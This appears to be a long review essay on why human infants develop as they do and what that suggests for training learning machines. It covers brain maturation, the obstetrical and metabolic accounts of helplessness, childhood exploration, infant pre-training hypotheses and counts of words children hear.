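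Some babies may simply mature faster and so both walk and talk early. Researchers cannot randomly assign babies to start walking, but they have run a similar experiment with reaching. Amy Needham and her colleagues gave three-month-olds, who could not yet grasp, mittens that stuck to toys. After a dozen or so short play sessions, these babies explored objects more than babies without the practice did. This is better evidence that one ability can cause progress in another. However, attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results, and the experiment did not test language.

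### Three accounts of why abilities appear when they do

The neuroscientist Mark Johnson distinguished three explanations for a new ability. On the maturational account, an ability appears when the brain region that supports it becomes ready, which is roughly how UChicago Medicine explained calculus. Wildenberg and colleagues found some support for this account in synapses. The number of synapses rose and fell at similar ages, measured in days, in macaques and mice. Because the two animals live very different lives, the researchers suspect that genes control the timing.

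But the timing of changes in behaviour may not match the timing of changes in the brain. Newborns make stepping movements when someone holds them upright, and the movements usually vanish within a few months. Many researchers have attributed this to the maturing cortex suppressing a reflex. Esther Thelen and her colleagues found that babies stepped more when held with their legs in water, which supports the legs' weight. The babies' legs had gained weight faster than strength, which explained much of the decline in stepping.

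In the skill-learning account, infancy is a period of practice. On this account, a baby learning to reach uses its brain much as an adult does when learning to juggle, with the same regions active during learning and less effort needed later. Young children do get plenty of practice. Karen Adolph and her colleagues recorded toddlers of 12 to 19 months at play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Practice alone less easily explains why a two-month-old, who has barely handled anything, already has visual categories.

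Johnson favours an account he calls interactive specialisation. Brain regions start with broad, overlapping responses, and each comes to respond to a narrower range of things through activity and competition with other regions. A new ability reflects a change in how several regions work together, including some that were already active. Infants' specialisation in human faces between six and nine months fits this account well. The visual cortex also distinguishes animate from inanimate things more sharply between two and nine months, which fits too, though maturing eyes and brains could produce this change without competition between regions. The account is the hardest of the three to refute because it allows for both inborn biases and learning.

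### Training abilities jointly or in stages

Each account suggests a different way to build a learning machine. Under the maturational account, a designer would add components on a schedule, starting with the senses. Under the skill-learning account, one general learner could practise everything, and the difficulty of each task would determine the order in which abilities appear. Interactive specialisation suggests training a single network on many abilities jointly and letting its parts specialise. Abilities trained jointly may still emerge at different times, and researchers have examined the order in which they emerge in a model trained on child video.

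Chomiak and Hu give several reasons why staging might help. Basic functions could stabilise before others depend on them, and keeping association neurons quiet at first would save energy. It would also limit the network's capacity. If $A$ neurons out of $N$ are active at a time, the number of possible patterns is

$$\frac{N!}{A!\,(N-A)!}$$

If three neurons are active at a time, a group of ten can form 120 patterns and a group of twenty can form 1,140. Chomiak and Hu suggest that starting with fewer available neurons could help a child find simple rules first. They take this idea from an experiment by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman.

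In 1993 Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences. It failed when it had its full memory and was given complex sentences from the start. It succeeded when he erased its memory every three or four words and gradually lengthened the interval. He got a similar result by ordering the sentences from simple to complex, which changes the data instead of the learner. But when Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the work in 1999, networks that started with the full language and full memory learned well, often better than those that started with less. Elman's result seems to have depended on details of how he trained the network.

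A closer parallel to hierarchical maturation is training a deep network one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. In 2007 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues compared this with joint training on images of handwritten digits. A network whose layers all trained together misread 2.4 per cent of the test digits. Training each layer in turn with labels, and then the whole network, reduced the error to 2.0 per cent. When the early stages learned the structure of the images without labels, the error fell to 1.2 per cent, so what the layers learned contributed more to the gain than the staging itself. By 2011 Bengio's group had found that networks with a different kind of unit did not need the staged start when they had plenty of labelled data. Staging had helped make up for a weakness in joint training that engineers later fixed in other ways.

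Training whole abilities one after another also risks erasing the earlier ones. Take a network with a single parameter $\theta$, whose error on task A is $(\theta-2)^2$ and on task B is $(\theta-4)^2$. Joint training minimises the sum and settles at 3, with an error of 1 on each task. Training on A and then only on B ends at 4, where the error is 0 on B but 4 on A. A large network often has settings that suit both tasks, but training on B alone does not push the network towards them. Engineers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, and research on learning tasks in sequence usually treats joint training as the standard to beat.

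Children avoid much of this problem because they keep using their earlier abilities as they learn new ones. A baby who begins to walk still looks, reaches and listens. The nearest machine equivalent would be to introduce tasks at different times but continue training on the earlier ones.

Comparing joint and staged training on fixed data would leave out the cascade, in which a new ability changes what the child experiences next. A baby who learns to walk gets new views and new replies from its mother, but a network that gets better at predicting movement in recorded video doesn't change the next recording. A fair comparison would need a learner that acts, such as a robot, with one version able to walk from the start and another able to walk only after it had learned to see and reach.

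## Are human babies born with unusually immature brains?

A foal can walk on the day it is born, while a human child usually takes about a year. Zoologists call a species precocial if its young can sense and move on their own at birth, and altricial if they are born helpless and undeveloped. Precocial mammals tend to have long pregnancies and small litters. Altricial ones, such as mice, have short pregnancies and large litters, and their young are born hairless with their eyes closed. Humans don't fit either group well. A human fetus can hear by the start of the last third of pregnancy and newborns' eyes are open, as in precocial species, but the child then depends on its parents for years (Charvet, de Sousa and Vassilopoulos, 2025, *Translating time*).

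The Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann called this mixture secondary altriciality. Other primates are precocial, so he thought human helplessness must have evolved later. He estimated that a human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months for the baby to match a newborn chimpanzee. Much of the familiar claim that humans are born too early comes from Portmann's work. If the claim is right, young babies may be helpless simply because their brains are unfinished, and we may learn little from their first months about how a general learner should work.

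### Why might pregnancy end early?

According to the obstetrical account, babies are born early because of the shape of the mother's pelvis. Walking upright favoured a compact pelvis while the brain was getting larger, so natural selection favoured mothers who gave birth before the baby's head grew too big to pass through. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named this conflict the obstetrical dilemma in 1960, though the idea is older.

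Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, proposed instead that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. They argued that human pregnancy is not short, since at 38 to 40 weeks it is longer than a chimpanzee's 32, and 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's weight. They then calculated how much wider a pelvis would have to be to deliver a baby whose brain was 40 per cent of adult size, roughly the proportion in newborn chimpanzees. The baby's brain would measure about 640 cubic centimetres instead of 350 to 400, but its head would be less than three centimetres wider, and some women already have a pelvis that much wider than average. In a study of 15 men and women, hip width also did not predict the leverage that the muscles steadying the pelvis have to resist during walking and running, so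 a wider pelvis need not make walking more tiring.

Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, reply that Washburn's argument was mainly about the shortening of the hipbone, so studies of pelvic width miss its foundation. They also tested the metabolic account's central number. Dunsworth and colleagues had put the limit on a pregnant woman's energy use at about 2.1 times her resting use before pregnancy. The calculation adds the energy she spends each day, $E_{\text{total}}$, to the energy stored in new protein and fat, and divides by the resting rate:

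$$\text{metabolic scope} = \frac{E_{\text{total}} + E_{\text{protein}} + E_{\text{fat}}}{E_{\text{resting, before pregnancy}}}$$

For the 12 British women whose measurements set the limit, the figures at 36 weeks were 2,689, 33 and 181 kilocalories a day, which add up to 2.01 times their resting rate of 1,446. Their energy use seemed to be levelling off. Cordey and colleagues pooled 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries. The average exceeded 2.1 in four of the studies, and across all 12, energy use kept rising towards birth. They calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks for its needs to reach the proposed limit. The studies were mostly small and measured energy in different ways, but a limit that so many women exceed is unlikely to set the date of birth by itself.

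*There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023) defends a weaker form of the obstetrical account. It accepts that human pregnancy is not cut short, and argues only that the need to fit through the birth canal is one of several influences on the length of pregnancy. According to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025), human ancestors walked upright millions of years before they showed a modern pattern of brain growth, and the mother's energy supply became limiting only after brains had already enlarged. If so, neither the birth canal nor the mother's energy supply could have started the change in brain growth. But *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* (2022) used computer models of fossil pelvises to argue that australopithecines, early upright walkers with small brains, already could not deliver a baby whose brain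 had reached as large a share of its adult size as a newborn ape's has.

Cusack and colleagues question the premise of both accounts, that humans are born at an exceptionally early stage of brain development. Comparisons with other mammals provide little evidence for it.

### A small share of a very large brain

The usual evidence for immaturity is the share of adult brain size that a newborn has. Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, compared this share across 140 species of placental mammals, including 44 primates. Human newborns had just under 25 per cent, the lowest figure of any primate in the sample. Published estimates for humans range from 20 to 30 per cent, somewhat below those from brain scans. The researchers also estimated how much the share had changed in each species since it split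 from its relatives, compared with the change expected by chance. On this measure, humans had moved towards a smaller share at birth faster than any other mammal in the sample.

Newborn brain size can be a smaller percentage of adult size because newborn brains are smaller or because adult brains are larger. If a newborn's brain measures 375 cubic centimetres and an adult's 1,500, the newborn's is 25 per cent of adult size. If adult brains measured only 900 cubic centimetres, the same newborn's brain would be 42 per cent of adult size without being any more mature. Gómez-Robles and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by comparing humans with the usual relationship between newborn and adult brain size in primates. Human adults had larger brains than this relationship predicts, but human newborns' brains were not smaller than predicted. Newborn brain size and pregnancy length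 have both increased slightly since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

The same method makes Portmann's 21-month pregnancy look implausible. The researchers scored how fast pregnancy length evolved, with positive scores meaning that it lengthened. Primates scored between −1.18 and 2.05, and humans scored 1.66. A 21-month pregnancy would have needed a score of 9.88, higher than that of any mammal in the study.

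### How far along is development at birth?

Another way to measure maturity is to ask which steps of brain development are complete at birth. Translating Time, a model that researchers have built up over more than two decades, matches ages across species in this way. The version behind most of these comparisons uses the dates of 271 developmental events in 18 mammal species. They include the first appearance of neurons in a particular structure, the start of myelination in a bundle of fibres, and the opening of the eyes. Events happen in such a similar order across species that the model can place them all on one scale, from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest. Apart from small adjustments for some groups, the day $t$ after conception on which an event happens depends on its score $s$:

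$$\ln t = a + b\,s$$

Here $a$ reflects when a species' brain development starts and $b$ how slowly it proceeds. The model's dates correlate with the observed ones at 0.993. Birth is not among the events, because it comes at very different stages in different species. To locate it, one puts the length of pregnancy $T$ into the same equation:

$$s_{\text{birth}} = \frac{\ln T - a}{b}$$

The scale is logarithmic and runs from 0 at the first event to 1 at the last. In mice, these events come 8.5 and 56.8 days after conception, so birth at 18.5 days falls at about 0.41. In humans, they come at 23.7 and 979 days, so birth at 270 days falls at about 0.65. A newborn mouse is still producing neurons for its cortex, whereas a human fetus has largely finished this three months before birth. Humans are born fairly late on this scale, though at an earlier stage than macaques.

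Great apes are a closer comparison. Gómez-Robles and colleagues used a version of the model based on adult brain size and pregnancy length, and put human birth at 0.695 and the births of other great apes between 0.728 and 0.756. Human pregnancy would have to last 321 days, or 10.7 months, for babies to be born at the apes' stage. But the 18 species behind the model include no apes, so the apes' scores are predictions. Charvet and colleagues used a larger set of 573 time points that includes observations of great apes. They found that human birth comes when expected relative to other events in development, as it does in chimpanzees and gorillas. Human babies may therefore be born about seven weeks early by ape standards, or they may not be early.

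| At birth | Humans | Other great apes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of pregnancy | 38 to 40 weeks | 32 to 38 weeks |
| Body weight as a share of the mother's | 6.0% | 2.3% to 4.8% |
| Brain size as a share of the adult's | Just under 25% | 35% to 40% in chimpanzees |
| Estimated stage of brain development (0 to 1) | 0.695 | 0.728 to 0.756 |

In the last two rows, brain share shows how much growth is still to come, while the event scale shows which steps are already complete. A species that evolves a larger adult brain will have more growing to do after birth, even if its newborns have completed nearly the same steps as before. Among primates, the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.29, not statistically significant).

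The event scale has its own limits. Its last event comes about two years after human birth, so a score of 0.65 does not mean that a newborn is 65 per cent of the way to an adult brain. More than half the events concern the production of neurons, which in humans happens mostly before birth. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* notes that the scale also leaves out the rest of the body.

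Even a small shift in the timing of birth could matter if it affected important steps in brain development. Gómez-Robles and colleagues estimated when 215 brain events would have happened in extinct human relatives, and found that 13 moved from before birth to after it as larger brains evolved. Most were the start of myelination in structures such as the hippocampus or the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. They calculated these dates from fossil brain sizes and assumed pregnancy lengths, and nobody knows how much the change affected learning.

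Newborn behaviour also suggests that humans and apes are similarly developed at birth. During their first 30 days, captive chimpanzees differed clearly from human babies on only one of 25 traits in a standard newborn assessment, muscle tone. Chimpanzees then sit, stand and walk sooner than humans. Human babies seem unfinished in large part because they move so poorly, but their senses already give them plenty to learn from.

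### What slows human neurons down?

After birth, human brains develop unusually slowly. The late pruning of spines in the prefrontal cortex is one example of this slowed development, or neoteny. Libé-Philippot (2025), in *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, estimates that synaptogenesis takes five to ten years in humans, months in macaques and weeks in mice.

At least part of this delay must be set inside the neurons. Researchers have grown human, chimpanzee and mouse neurons from stem cells and transplanted them into the brains of mice, where each kind matured at its own species' pace. The delay therefore can't be explained entirely by neurons waiting for experience during a long childhood or for signals from a slowly growing body. In one comparison described in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024), human neurons at first grew their dendrites more slowly than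 chimpanzee neurons but ended up with more complex ones.

Some of the delay comes from SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C, genes that only humans have. They are duplicates of an older gene, SRGAP2A, and appeared as the genus *Homo* emerged. The older gene's protein competes at the synapse with the protein SYNGAP1, which holds back synaptic development. The human duplicates seem to make SRGAP2A less able to compete, so SYNGAP1 builds up and synapses mature later. When researchers added the human genes to mouse neurons, synapses matured more slowly. When they reduced the genes' activity in human neurons transplanted into mice, the neurons reached the synapse density of a five- to ten-year-old child within 18 months. Because adding the genes slows maturation and reducing their activity speeds it up, this is the best-supported of the proposed causes. The delay may also matter for health, since neurons with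 only one working copy of the SYNGAP1 gene form synapses too early, and damage to that gene is an important cause of intellectual disability and autism.

A second proposed cause is that epigenetic marks slow the maturation of neurons. These marks are chemical changes to DNA and the proteins that package it, and they affect which genes a cell can use without altering the genes themselves. Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, attribute the slow timetable to these marks. Drug experiments also suggest this. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* (2024) reports that a mixture of compounds, two of which target epigenetic controls, made human neurons in a dish mature faster.

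A third possibility, which Ryohei Iwata and his colleagues investigated in 2023, is that human neurons mature slowly because their metabolism is slow. Mitochondria, which provide most of a cell's usable energy, consume less oxygen in developing human neurons than in mouse ones. *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models* reports that raising mitochondrial metabolism made human neurons mature faster, both in a dish and after transplantation, while suppressing it made mouse neurons mature more slowly. Human cells also break down their proteins more slowly and take longer to divide.

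These causes may well work together, and general cellular slowness is unlikely to be enough alone. Human stem-cell neurons take only two to three times as long to form as mouse neurons, according to *Old enough to be a model?* (2026), whereas Libé-Philippot's estimates for synaptogenesis differ by a factor of dozens or more. He suggests that having several mechanisms that slow development keeps it on schedule if one fails, and might also let different parts of the brain mature at different speeds.

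Some slow development is common to large-brained mammals. Pattaro, Ghibaudi and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, review evidence on neurons that form before birth and then stay immature for years before joining a circuit. These neurons are much more common in the cortex of large-brained species than in mice.

### A shared timetable in mice and macaques

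Wildenberg and colleagues found that synapses develop on a similar schedule in mice and macaques. This counts against the idea that longer-lived animals with more complex behaviour generally grow synapses more slowly, and it contradicts the estimate of weeks for mice and months for macaques. In one layer of the macaque visual cortex, dendrites had 0.31 spine synapses per micrometre at 7 days after birth, 2.44 at 75 days and 0.86 at about eight years. The mouse count peaked at 105 days and was lower at a year and a half. The two animals differed in their inhibitory synapses, which make a neuron less likely to fire. Macaques pruned the ones on the bodies of their neurons, and mice did not.

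The study used just 11 mice and three macaques, all male. Each macaque was a different age, so the true peak could come well before or after 75 days, although Rakic's older counts suggest a similar age. The match also depends on counting age from birth. Mice are born at a much earlier stage of development, and in their first week their neurons had roughly a fortieth as many spine synapses as the macaque's. Counted from conception, the macaque peak would come months after the mouse peak.

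Synapses take far longer to develop in humans than in mice or macaques, and Bianchi's counts showed a late peak in chimpanzees too. Wildenberg and colleagues therefore suggest that slow synapse development arose in the hominids, the great apes and humans, possibly in a single large step. However, the human and chimpanzee counts come from thin slices of tissue, while the mouse and macaque counts come from three-dimensional reconstructions. If the suggestion is right, SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C cannot have started the delay, because chimpanzees lack both genes, but the genes could have lengthened a delay that human ancestors already had. Reconstructing chimpanzee and human tissue in three dimensions too would help to show when the slowdown began.

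## What could a long, helpless childhood be good for?

A human baby cannot feed itself or escape from danger, and children depend on others for years. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, notes that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, while children in foraging societies take at least fifteen years. Natural selection may have kept this slow development, despite its disadvantages, because it brings some benefit. Caring for helpless babies may have selected for intelligence in parents, childhood may give people time to explore, or infants may spend their first months on something like pre-training. These proposals could all be partly true, since some concern the helpless first year and others the long childhood that follows it.

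### Helpless babies and intelligent parents

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, propose a feedback loop. As in the obstetrical account, a species with large brains has to give birth early. Babies born early are more helpless, so they need more intelligent parents, who have larger brains still. To check whether such a loop could sustain itself, the researchers built a model in which each individual inherits an adult head radius $R$, an age at birth $T$ (in months from conception) and a level of intelligence. The head grows along an S-shaped curve, so that at age $x$ its radius is

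$$g(x,R) = R\,e^{-b\,e^{-cx}}$$

with $b$ and $c$ fitted to measurements of newborns. A child must first survive birth, which becomes unlikely once its head radius exceeds a limit $V$ of 5.48 centimetres. It must then survive the $M$ months until maturity, at a monthly risk that halves when the parent's intelligence $I_p$ doubles:

$$P(\text{survival}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V-g(T,R))}} \times e^{-\gamma M/I_p}$$

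The table gives the results for two head sizes and two ages at birth, with $\gamma = 0.4$ and the parent's intelligence set equal to the head radius, as in Piantadosi and Kidd's map of survival rates.

| Age at birth and adult head radius | Survives birth | Survives childhood | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months, 4.2 cm | 98% | 37% | 36% |
| 9 months, 8.4 cm | 87% | 60% | 52% |
| 16 months, 4.2 cm | 81% | 71% | 58% |
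| 16 months, 8.4 cm | 7% | 84% | 6% |

If babies are born after nine months of gestation, a large head is an advantage, because intelligent parents save more children than difficult births kill. If they were born after sixteen months, a large head would be disastrous, because difficult births would kill too many. Early birth therefore favours large brains, which in turn favour early birth.

Piantadosi and Kidd also simulated populations of 1,000 individuals over 100 generations. Only populations that already had early births and fairly large brains entered the loop, while those with late births tended towards smaller brains and even later births. So the model shows that runaway selection is possible, but something else must have brought human ancestors to that starting point. The results also depend on the chosen constants. The model's simplified definition of maturity looks especially doubtful.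 A child counts as mature when its head reaches 99 per cent of adult size, which with these constants happens about twenty months after conception, long before a real child can manage without its parents.

To test the idea on real animals, Piantadosi and Kidd used weaning age as a measure of helplessness and compared it with intelligence scores pooled from many laboratory tests. Across 23 non-human primate genera (groups of closely related species), those that weaned later tended to score higher. The rank correlation was 0.62, so in about four out of five pairs of genera, the one that weaned later had the higher score. The relationship held after the researchers corrected for shared ancestry. It also stayed significant, or very nearly so, when they controlled for each of 18 measures of brain and body size in turn.

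This correlation could also arise because intelligent species have more to learn and therefore wean later. Crows and parrots are intelligent and depend on their parents for a long time, but they hatch from eggs, so the size of the birth canal cannot have linked the two traits in birds. Piantadosi and Kidd respond that childcare can favour intelligence in birds too, but without the runaway loop.

Humans are also an awkward case for the model. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth, who helped develop the metabolic account of birth, points out that mothers in traditional societies wean their children at two and a half to three years, which is early for an ape of our size (Dunsworth (2016), in *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain*). Human children are unusual in how long adults feed them after weaning. She adds that babies became harder to carry when human ancestors lost the grasping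 foot, a change that fossil footprints date to at least 3.6 million years ago. No one has tested whether human parenting needs more intelligence than ape parenting. In the model, births also come earlier as brains grow, but human pregnancy seems to have lengthened slightly.

### A protected time to explore

Gopnik starts from a problem that every learner faces. Someone choosing a restaurant can go back to an old favourite or try a new place. The favourite guarantees a good meal, while the new place may be worse but provides information. Computer scientists call the first choice exploiting and the second exploring. Exploring is usually most useful early, because the learner knows least then and has the most time left to use what it finds. Gopnik proposes that human life is organised this way. Adults feed and protect children, who are free to explore because they don't yet have to get results.

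The same trade-off applies to ideas. A learner that makes only small improvements to its current explanation may get stuck on one that is better than anything similar but much worse than some very different alternative. Engineers call this a local optimum. Simulated annealing, a search method named after the heating and slow cooling of metal, reduces the problem by adding randomness. The algorithm always accepts a change that improves the solution. It accepts a change that makes the solution worse by an amount $\Delta$ with probability

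$$p = e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the algorithm accepts a change that costs one point 61 per cent of the time. At 0.2, it does so less than 1 per cent of the time. The search therefore begins by jumping around widely and ends by refining one solution. Gopnik compares young children to the hot phase and adults to the cool one, and connects the change with pruning and the slow growth of prefrontal control.

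Some experiments fit this comparison. In one from Gopnik's laboratory, adults and preschoolers chose which blocks to put on a machine that gave rewards for some blocks and penalties for others. The penalized blocks combined two particular features, such as black and striped. After one loss, adults tended to avoid every block that shared a feature with the bad one, such as all black blocks, so they never saw evidence that their rule was wrong. The preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the real rule. Gopnik acknowledges that adults do better than children on most laboratory tasks, so such results show an advantage for children only on particular kinds of problem.

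*Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) tested the cooling analogy more directly. The study analysed how 281 people aged 5 to 55 searched for rewards on a grid of 64 tiles, where neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards and each round allowed 25 choices. Choices became less random with age, but people also changed in how far they generalised from one tile to its neighbours and how much they sought out tiles they were unsure about. Young children explored more than adults without finding better tiles. The researchers concluded that cooling describes the development of the whole learning strategy, which changes a great deal in childhood and then settles. However, the game was too short to show whether extra exploration at six is useful at twenty, and the study compared different people at different ages.

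For *The elaboration of exploratory play*, Pelz and Kidd (2020) gave 105 children, aged from nearly two to twelve, a tablet cooking game with no goals or instructions, and recorded five minutes of play. They measured repetition by compressing the list of each child's actions, because a repetitive list makes a smaller file. Older children played in more varied ways and discovered more new items per touch, which is harder to reconcile with Gopnik's account. Age explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in discoveries, and toddlers' clumsier fingers may account for part of the difference. Still, exploration seems to become more skilful during childhood, even if willingness to consider unlikely explanations declines.

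Nearly all of the human evidence comes from children who can already walk and talk. It may help explain why childhood is long, but much of the exploration involves handling objects, which young babies can hardly do.

### Are helpless infants pre-training?

Cusack and colleagues address the helpless period itself. Their argument has five steps:

1. Newborns' senses and many of their brain networks already work, so an unfinished brain does not fully explain their helplessness.
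2. For most of the first year, infants know too few words to learn much from labels, and can do too little to learn much from rewards for large movements.
3. They do receive plenty of sights, sounds and touches, which is what self-supervised learning needs.
4. In machines, self-supervised pre-training on broad data makes later tasks quicker to learn and raises final performance, especially in large networks.
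5. The human brain is a very large network, so evolution may have favoured a long period of such learning before children start on complex tasks such as walking and talking.

Large networks benefit most from broad pre-training because they can solve a narrow task in many different ways. A network trained only on that task often learns quirks of the examples and then adapts poorly to anything else. Broad pre-training pushes it towards features that are useful for many tasks.

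The most distinctive claim concerns how helplessness and learning fit together. Many networks have two parts. An encoder $e$ turns the input $x$ into a representation, a list of numbers that captures its important features, and an output part $h$ turns the representation into a category or an action:

$$\text{output} = h(e(x))$$

Cusack and colleagues propose that helpless infants are training $e$, and that its representations are not yet connected to outputs. A two-month-old's visual cortex could then distinguish cats from trees even though the baby can't yet use the distinction.

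They support this with work on simulated bodies. A network that learns one movement task, such as walking, from rewards has to retrain completely to learn another, such as running. One that first watches without acting, then practises with rewards, can adapt to many tasks. This shows that a passive stage can help, but the argument also depends on early action being harmful. Otherwise a baby could walk at one month and continue pre-training while moving around. Acting early might cause overfitting to a few tasks, but no one has shown that this happens in infants.

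Cusack and colleagues derive several predictions, and existing evidence bears on most of them.

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Infants' representations first resemble those of self-supervised networks, and later those of supervised ones | At two months, networks trained with and without labels both match better than an untrained one |
| Frontal areas that choose actions, and temporal areas that classify things, join in after the helpless period | Paying attention to sights already engages the prefrontal cortex early in the first year |
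| Species with longer helpless periods learn visual features that support skills only humans have | Humans and macaques have quite similar visual representations |
| Babies learn about the non-social world at least as fast as about people | Unresolved |
| Longer helplessness goes with higher intelligence across species | Weaning ages in primates fit, but other accounts also predict this |

Cusack and colleagues note in their own review that babies whose movement or executive control networks are disrupted at birth develop motor skills more slowly. This suggests that both networks already support motor learning in the first months, which is hard to reconcile with a purely passive stage. They also leave open how much of infants' helplessness comes from the body, and Thelen's stepping experiments support the idea that some of it does.

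### Infants act from the start

The sharpest criticism came from Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents* (2025). They agree that infants learn from statistical patterns, but reject the idea that infants go through a stage when this learning is disconnected from goals and actions. Within weeks of birth, babies learn from rewards and cry in ways that bring carers to them. Between two and five months, they start making sounds to get adults to respond.

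A well-known experiment supports the same point. When researchers tie a baby's leg to an overhead mobile so that kicking moves it, babies of two to three months kick more, as Xu and Triesch (2026) recount in *Infants and Mobiles*. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* reports the same learning in three-month-olds in Tajikistan who had spent most of their lives with their limbs bound in cradles. They kicked more with the leg attached to the mobile than with the free one. This disproves the strict claim that early representations have no connection to action. The weaker claim that babies can act on only a small part of what they represent could still be true.

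Zettersten and colleagues also object that babies do not develop abilities one at a time. By three months, babies' own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do, and by three to four months language starts to influence how they categorise things. Newborns are also more capable than the word "helpless" implies. They turn towards the breast, seek eye contact and soon smile, all of which help to secure food and care.

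Differences between children pose a direct challenge to the theory that the helpless period is for pre-training. If the theory is right, babies who start moving sooner should learn less well later. Yet babies who walk earlier tend to develop language earlier too. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but not decisively. Babies who mature faster might also finish their pre-training sooner. And a baby who walks at ten months has had most of the helpless period of one who walks at twelve, so the theory might still be right about the much larger difference between human babies and foals, which walk within a few hours of birth.

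On his Bluesky feed (2025), Cusack called the criticism "thoughtful" and announced a published response. He and his colleagues had already conceded in the original article that infants learn actively, and that curiosity and rewards from carers probably contribute. If they give these factors a large role, their theory becomes more plausible but loses much of its explanation for helplessness, because that explanation depended on learning that does not yet drive action. Passive learning can be effective, though. In a study described in Lancaster University's *New paper on curiosity and word learning in infants*, children just under two learned words equally well whether or not they chose what to learn about.

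Zettersten and colleagues suggest that helplessness gives infants time to learn from other people. Kliesch (2025), in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, describes how this might work. Chimpanzees walk at three to five months and spend their early life clinging to their mothers. Human babies walk much later, and carers often put them down and face them. A baby who reaches for a toy and fails may get it from an adult, and so learn to get things through adults. With enough repetition, the failed reach can turn into pointing. In Neuroscience News' *Why Human Babies Evolved to Be So Dependent*, the psychologist Stuart Hammond similarly attributes much of human social development to babies having keen senses but weak movement. On these accounts, a baby's immobility shapes what it learns, regardless of why babies are immobile.

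### What would tell the proposals apart?

Repeated brain scans of the same infants could distinguish Gopnik's account from the foundation-model hypothesis. Gopnik's comparison with annealing implies that the search narrows gradually, but does not specify the kind of learning involved. Cusack and colleagues expect the mechanism to change around the end of the first year, when supervised learning becomes important. The scans would have to be much less noisy than those of two-month-olds have been so far.

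Differences in childrearing offer another test. Some carers encourage babies to sit and walk early, while others restrict their movement. Zettersten and colleagues recommend comparing children within and across cultures to see whether a longer period of limited movement makes later learning more efficient, as the foundation-model hypothesis predicts. Kliesch's account implies that responsive carers matter most. Families differ in many other ways, so a more convincing test would randomly assign babies to extra motor practice, as Needham's trial did with sticky mittens, and also follow their language and learning for several years.

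The feedback model needs evidence about survival. Californian mothers with at least thirteen years of education lost about half as many infants as those with eleven years or fewer. Piantadosi and Kidd cite this as support for the model, but education also brings money and better medical care. Long-term records of wild apes could show more clearly whether mothers who solve problems better also raise more of their young.

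Even a clear benefit today would not show why helplessness evolved. The gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull let the head change shape in the birth canal, but Charles Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles have them too, and they only need to get out of an egg. The gaps must have existed before mammals benefited from them. Helplessness could have a similar history. Gopnik notes that a longer childhood might follow from a longer life or from the time a large brain takes to grow. Human neurons also mature slowly for reasons inside the cell, and infants may just make good use of the delay. To show that selection favoured helplessness because it helped learning, researchers would need evidence that ancestors who stayed helpless for longer learned more and, as a result, left more surviving children.

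## How much experience does a child learn from?

If infants spend their first year on something like pre-training, their data can be compared with a network's. Frank estimated in 2023 that a large language model receives ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as a child. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Such figures depend on assumptions about what a child hears and what counts as data, and different assumptions can widen, narrow or even reverse the gap.

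### Words heard in a day

The most useful counts of the speech around children come from recorders that they wear all day. Between 2006 and 2009, researchers recorded 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area with children aged two months to four years. Each child carried a recorder in a chest pocket, and software estimated how many adult words were spoken nearby. The 3,213 twelve-hour recordings averaged about 13,000 words a day. The average was somewhat higher before five months of age and hardly changed after that.

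At that rate, a child hears about 9.5 million words by its second birthday and 47 million by its tenth. The second figure is less certain, because the study stopped at age four, and older children also hear teachers and friends and learn to read. Even for babies, the count has errors in both directions. The software left out television, other children and overlapping voices, but it counted what parents said to each other and some of what they said while the child napped, when they left the recorder running nearby.

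Daily word counts also vary widely between families, from about 3,200 to 45,500 in another set of day-long recordings of children aged two to four. Over two years, those rates would add up to 2.3 million and 33 million words. Cusack and colleagues assumed a million words a month, or about 33,000 a day, which is two and a half times the Denver average.

### Recording the first thousand days

A recorder worn for one day a month captures about 3 per cent of a child's days. Researchers at Princeton University tried to record most of the waking time that children spend at home. They put cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 American homes with 17 infants (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026, *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*). Each home had 4 to 14 devices, which ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days.

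The cameras switched off after dinner, and parents could pause them at any time. Parents had two weeks to request deletions before processing began, and over the study they had 297 hours removed. The children can have their own recordings deleted when they turn 18.

The raw recordings total about 1.18 million hours, which is more time than 17 infants could live through in three years. The total is this high because several devices recorded the same minutes. In the eight homes that the team has fully processed, counting each minute once leaves about 4,800 to 12,300 hours per home.

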